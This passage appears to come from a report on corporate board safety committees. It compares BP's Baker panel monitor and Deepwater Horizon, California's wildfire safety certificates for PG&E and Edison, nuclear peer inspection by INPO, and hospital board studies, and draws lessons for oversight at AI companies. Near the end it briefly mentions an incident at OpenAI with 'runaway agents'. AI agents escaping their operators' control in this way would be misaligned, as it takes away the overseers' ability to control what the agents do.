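The Baker panel found that BP's board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that managers built an effective system for process safety, but it did not accuse the directors of breaking the law. The panel never met the board. It relied on the annual reports, parts of some minutes and a presentation by BP's corporate secretary, so it could not judge how hard the directors had pressed for answers.

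### The independent expert and Deepwater Horizon

The panel recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. In May 2007, BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had served on the panel. He reported to the chairman of the board's safety committee, and his funding came through the company secretary's office, which had no role in running the business.

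BP's directors therefore had an expert whom management did not control, though the argument against board committees assumes that directors lack one. Wilson visited the refineries, agreed his work plan with the committee each year and published his annual reports. But he was measuring progress on recommendations he had helped to write, so he was not well placed to notice what the panel had missed.

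His remit was also narrow. It covered BP's progress on the panel's ten recommendations at its five American refineries and did not cover drilling.

According to BP's *Form 20-F* for 2009, the committee met seven times that year. Tony Hayward, the chief executive, led management's reporting at every meeting, and Wilson reported at five. The committee discussed the refineries, a fatal helicopter crash in the North Sea, BP's tankers, security, and plans for a pandemic. The directors ended each meeting with a session without executives. The published list of topics does not include deepwater drilling, but the directors may still have heard about it, since they received company-wide safety data and the head of exploration and production attended some meetings.

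The committee wrote that it received information "in sufficient depth to provide overall assurance" of management's commitment to safety. The key safety measures that counted toward executives' bonuses, including oil spills, all improved in 2009. BP (2010) announced that it had filed the report on March 5. Around the same time, the committee visited the Texas City refinery to see how much it had improved.

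On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for almost three months. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig had misread a pressure test that indicated the cement had not sealed the well. A presidential commission found that BP had no standard procedure for conducting or interpreting this test. Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

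A drilling expert might not have prevented the accident, because the crew misread the test within a few hours and no board adviser would have been there. But one with Wilson's access could have asked how crews decided whether a well had passed, and might have discovered months earlier that BP had no standard answer.

Wilson's work was probably still worthwhile. In March 2010 he reported that the refineries had improved significantly but still needed much work. But good news about the refineries may also have made the directors more confident in BP's safety overall. The same could happen at the taxi company. If a steering motor failed and hurt a passenger, the committee might hire an excellent steering expert, who would report every quarter that the steering was improving without ever opening the simulator's list of vehicles.

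After the blowout, BP gave its directors detailed briefings on deepwater drilling, and each member of the safety committee visited the Gulf. BP also appointed Frank Bowman to the board. He was another member of Baker's panel and had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. When the board reviewed its own performance, it concluded that directors should visit more of BP's operations, including its exploration and production business.

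### California's bargain with its electric utilities

California gives its electric utilities a financial reason to form safety committees. In November 2018, a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. In July 2019, the state passed AB 1054. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054 analysis* (2019), the law created a fund for future wildfire damage, paid for by utilities and their customers.

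The law also created a safety certificate. Section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code requires the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety to issue one to a utility that documents that it meets certain conditions, including having a board safety committee whose members have "relevant safety experience". The office's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* lists seven conditions, which also include an approved wildfire plan, an approved executive pay structure, and an agreement to act on the latest assessment of the company's safety culture.

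The certificate can be worth a great deal of money, because when a certified utility asks to recover the costs of a fire its equipment started, regulators presume the utility acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise.

The regulator checks the committee mostly through documents. For its first certificate, in 2019, PG&E named seven independent directors and described each one's safety training and work experience. The regulator can use this to rule out a committee without safety experience, but it learns little about what the members do at their meetings. A more demanding provision of the 2019 law requires a utility to tell the state every quarter what its safety committee recommended and what the company did about the previous quarter's recommendations. An AI company could easily adopt this practice, since the report takes only a few pages and shows whether the company acts on the committee's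 recommendations.

In 2019 PG&E brought in ten new directors and kept only three of the old ones. State lawmakers complained about the new directors' ties to Wall Street, and Courthouse News reported that regulators gave PG&E 20 days to provide information about its directors' safety backgrounds. As a condition of leaving bankruptcy in 2020, PG&E had to appoint an independent safety adviser and keep its safety and nuclear oversight committees.

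In January 2021, PG&E received another safety certificate. Utility Dive's *CPUC safety certification eases PG&E access to wildfire insurance fund* (2021) reported that the regulator found PG&E had met the "minimum requirements", which included creating a board safety committee.

Three months later, the state's utilities commission put PG&E under closer supervision. The company had ranked its power lines by fire risk but did less than 5 percent of its extra tree-trimming in 2020 on the 20 riskiest. In July 2021 a tree fell against a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The federal judge who had supervised PG&E's criminal probation for five years called the company "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in January 2022.

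A lay director could also have caught the tree-trimming failure by comparing the list of the riskiest lines with the list of lines where the company had trimmed trees. It is unclear whether anyone on the committee asked for both lists.

PG&E's record has since improved. It now sets many of its lines to cut power within a fraction of a second when something touches them, and it reported no major wildfires from its equipment in 2023 or 2024. The committee may have helped, but PG&E also had a new chief executive, close state supervision and strong financial reasons to change. Southern California Edison held a valid certificate in January 2025, when the Eaton Fire killed at least 17 people near Los Angeles. The federal government has sued Edison, alleging that its equipment started the fire.

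### Outside judgment at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have the most developed system for telling company leaders what plant managers might not tell them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American companies with reactors realized that an accident at one plant could close all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

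INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of its members are on loan from other companies' plants, so they know what good work looks like and what managers tend to hide. The team spends about two weeks watching operators in the control room and following maintenance crews. It then takes its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. A director who asks for the report and the rating gets an assessment that plant managers did not write.

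Companies have several reasons to care about their rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A good rating lowers their payments to the industry's mutual insurer. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes meetings at which chief executives saw how their plants compared with everyone else's. INPO can also appeal directly to a company's directors. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors, blaming top management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

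Most plants also have an outside review board, usually made up of senior engineers from elsewhere in the company and consultants such as retired executives of other utilities. The review board meets a few times a year, reads incident reports, tours the plant and writes to the company's head of nuclear operations. A committee of directors can ask for those letters and speak to the review board's chair. Because the company appoints the review board's members, they are less independent than INPO's inspectors.

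PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant has an additional committee whose members PG&E does not choose. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state energy commission each appoint one of its three experts, who question PG&E's staff at public meetings. The committee can only make recommendations, but anyone can read these, including PG&E's directors.

These layers of oversight can all miss the same problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years, while the plant had a review board, visits from INPO and inspectors from the NRC.

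American reactors have become more reliable since INPO began its work. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Stricter regulation and better equipment also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer inspection.

The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon wanted the oil industry to create a body similar to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It warned against placing the new body inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but the industry did so anyway in 2011. AI companies would face a further obstacle. Most of the utilities that founded INPO had local monopolies, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic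 would almost certainly learn something valuable to a competitor.

### What the hospital studies found

Each of these cases involves a few companies, so it is easy to infer too much from one accident. Research on hospitals covers hundreds of boards. Jha and Epstein surveyed board chairs for *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010). AHCJ's *When quality matters to boards, hospitals do better* (2009) reports a sample of 1,000 nonprofit American hospitals, and 722 of the chairs replied.

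Fewer than half of the chairs ranked quality of care in the top two of six possible priorities, which included finances and business strategy. O'Reilly (2009) reported that only 44 percent of boards treated quality as one of the two main criteria for judging their chief executive.

Hospitals whose boards gave priority to quality scored higher on the Hospital Quality Alliance's public measures of how often hospitals gave recommended treatments, such as aspirin after a heart attack. Jha and Epstein found large differences between what boards did at high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals. Those differences don't show how much a low-scoring hospital would improve if its board behaved differently, and a hospital could give recommended treatments more often without saving more lives.

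In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied how boards might influence care, using surveys covering both boards and front-line managers at hospitals in the United States and England. Hospitals with better management practices provided better care, and hospitals with better boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely. This fits the idea that directors improve safety by changing what managers pay attention to.

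All of these results are correlations, and good hospitals may form good boards rather than the reverse. A well-run hospital might attract better directors, or have enough money that its board can spend its meetings on patients instead of debts. Suppose there are 100 well-run hospitals that give the right treatment 95 percent of the time, and 100 badly run ones that give it 85 percent of the time. Eighty of the well-run hospitals have attentive boards, but only 20 of the badly run ones do. Hospitals with attentive boards would average 93 percent and the rest 87 percent, a gap of six points, even if the boards had no effect.

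A better test would use an outside event that forced only some boards to change, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forced change at companies without enough independent directors. The hospital surveys had no such event.

Jha helped to run a similar survey in England, where 132 of 171 chairs replied. They knew more about quality than American chairs did, and their boards spent more of their time on it, but the link between a board's attention to quality and its hospital's results was generally weaker.

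Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were. In the American survey, 58 percent of chairs of low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital was better than typical, and none thought it was worse. The scores were public, so these directors did not have to rely on management, but a second source of information does little for a board that never compares it with what managers say.

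ECRI's *Study Examines Hospital Governing Board Practices That Improve Quality of Care* (2012) describes research that covered 445 hospitals and recommended that boards have a committee on quality. The most common practice was regularly reviewing the hospital's quality results. A board can review results for years without doing much about them, as BP's did.

### Four conditions compared

The cases differ in whether the committee has a source of information outside management, whether its remit covers the hazard that could cause a disaster, whether it can stop work, and whether an outside body checks the committee. Each of these affects whether a committee can do its job.

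| | Source outside management | Remit covers the actual hazard | Power to stop work | Outside body checks the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, 2007 to April 2010 | Yes, on American refineries | Broad on paper, but the expert's excluded drilling | None listed | No regular check |
| California utilities | Yes, from safety culture assessments and regulators | Yes, wildfires | Not required by the law | Yes, mostly on paper |
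| American nuclear plants | Yes, from INPO and review boards | Yes, the whole plant | The company and the NRC have it | The NRC and INPO mainly check the plant |
| American hospitals | Yes, from public scores | Partly, as scores cover only some treatments | The board can bar a doctor from practicing there | Yes, accreditors and Medicare |
| OpenAI | Partly, from embedded assessors | Partly, as each assessor has a narrow task | Yes, it can delay a release | Yes, two attorneys general |
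| Other companies in the accord | Promised | Safety controls, not release decisions | Unclear | No |
| Vehicle companies | Some hire assessors | Varies | Mostly in managers' hands | Regulators check vehicles, not boards |

No case proves that any one of these conditions is essential. American nuclear plants meet most of them, but they also have a regulator with inspectors permanently on site, who might keep the plants fairly safe even if the directors did nothing. Boeing's safety committee met often and had a remit focused on aircraft, but it heard mainly from managers.

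Among AI companies, OpenAI comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Anthropic has given METR's evaluators closer access than OpenAI has given its evaluators, but it has only promised to create an independent committee that would hear from them.

Vehicle companies do worse on the first three conditions, at least for their directors. Regulators partly make up for this. California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars three weeks after one dragged a pedestrian, without waiting for Cruise's board to act.

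AI companies most resemble BP in the remit of their assessors. Assessors such as Apollo and SecureBio each study one serious danger, and a committee that hears regularly about that danger could become reassured about all the others. A company that, like OpenAI, has just had an incident with runaway agents will be especially tempted to spend its assessors' time on preventing another.

A safety committee can protect itself by keeping a list of everything that could cause a disaster, with the name of the last person outside management who examined each item and the date. In March 2010, BP's list would have had Wilson's name and a recent date beside refinery explosions, but quite possibly nothing beside well blowouts.
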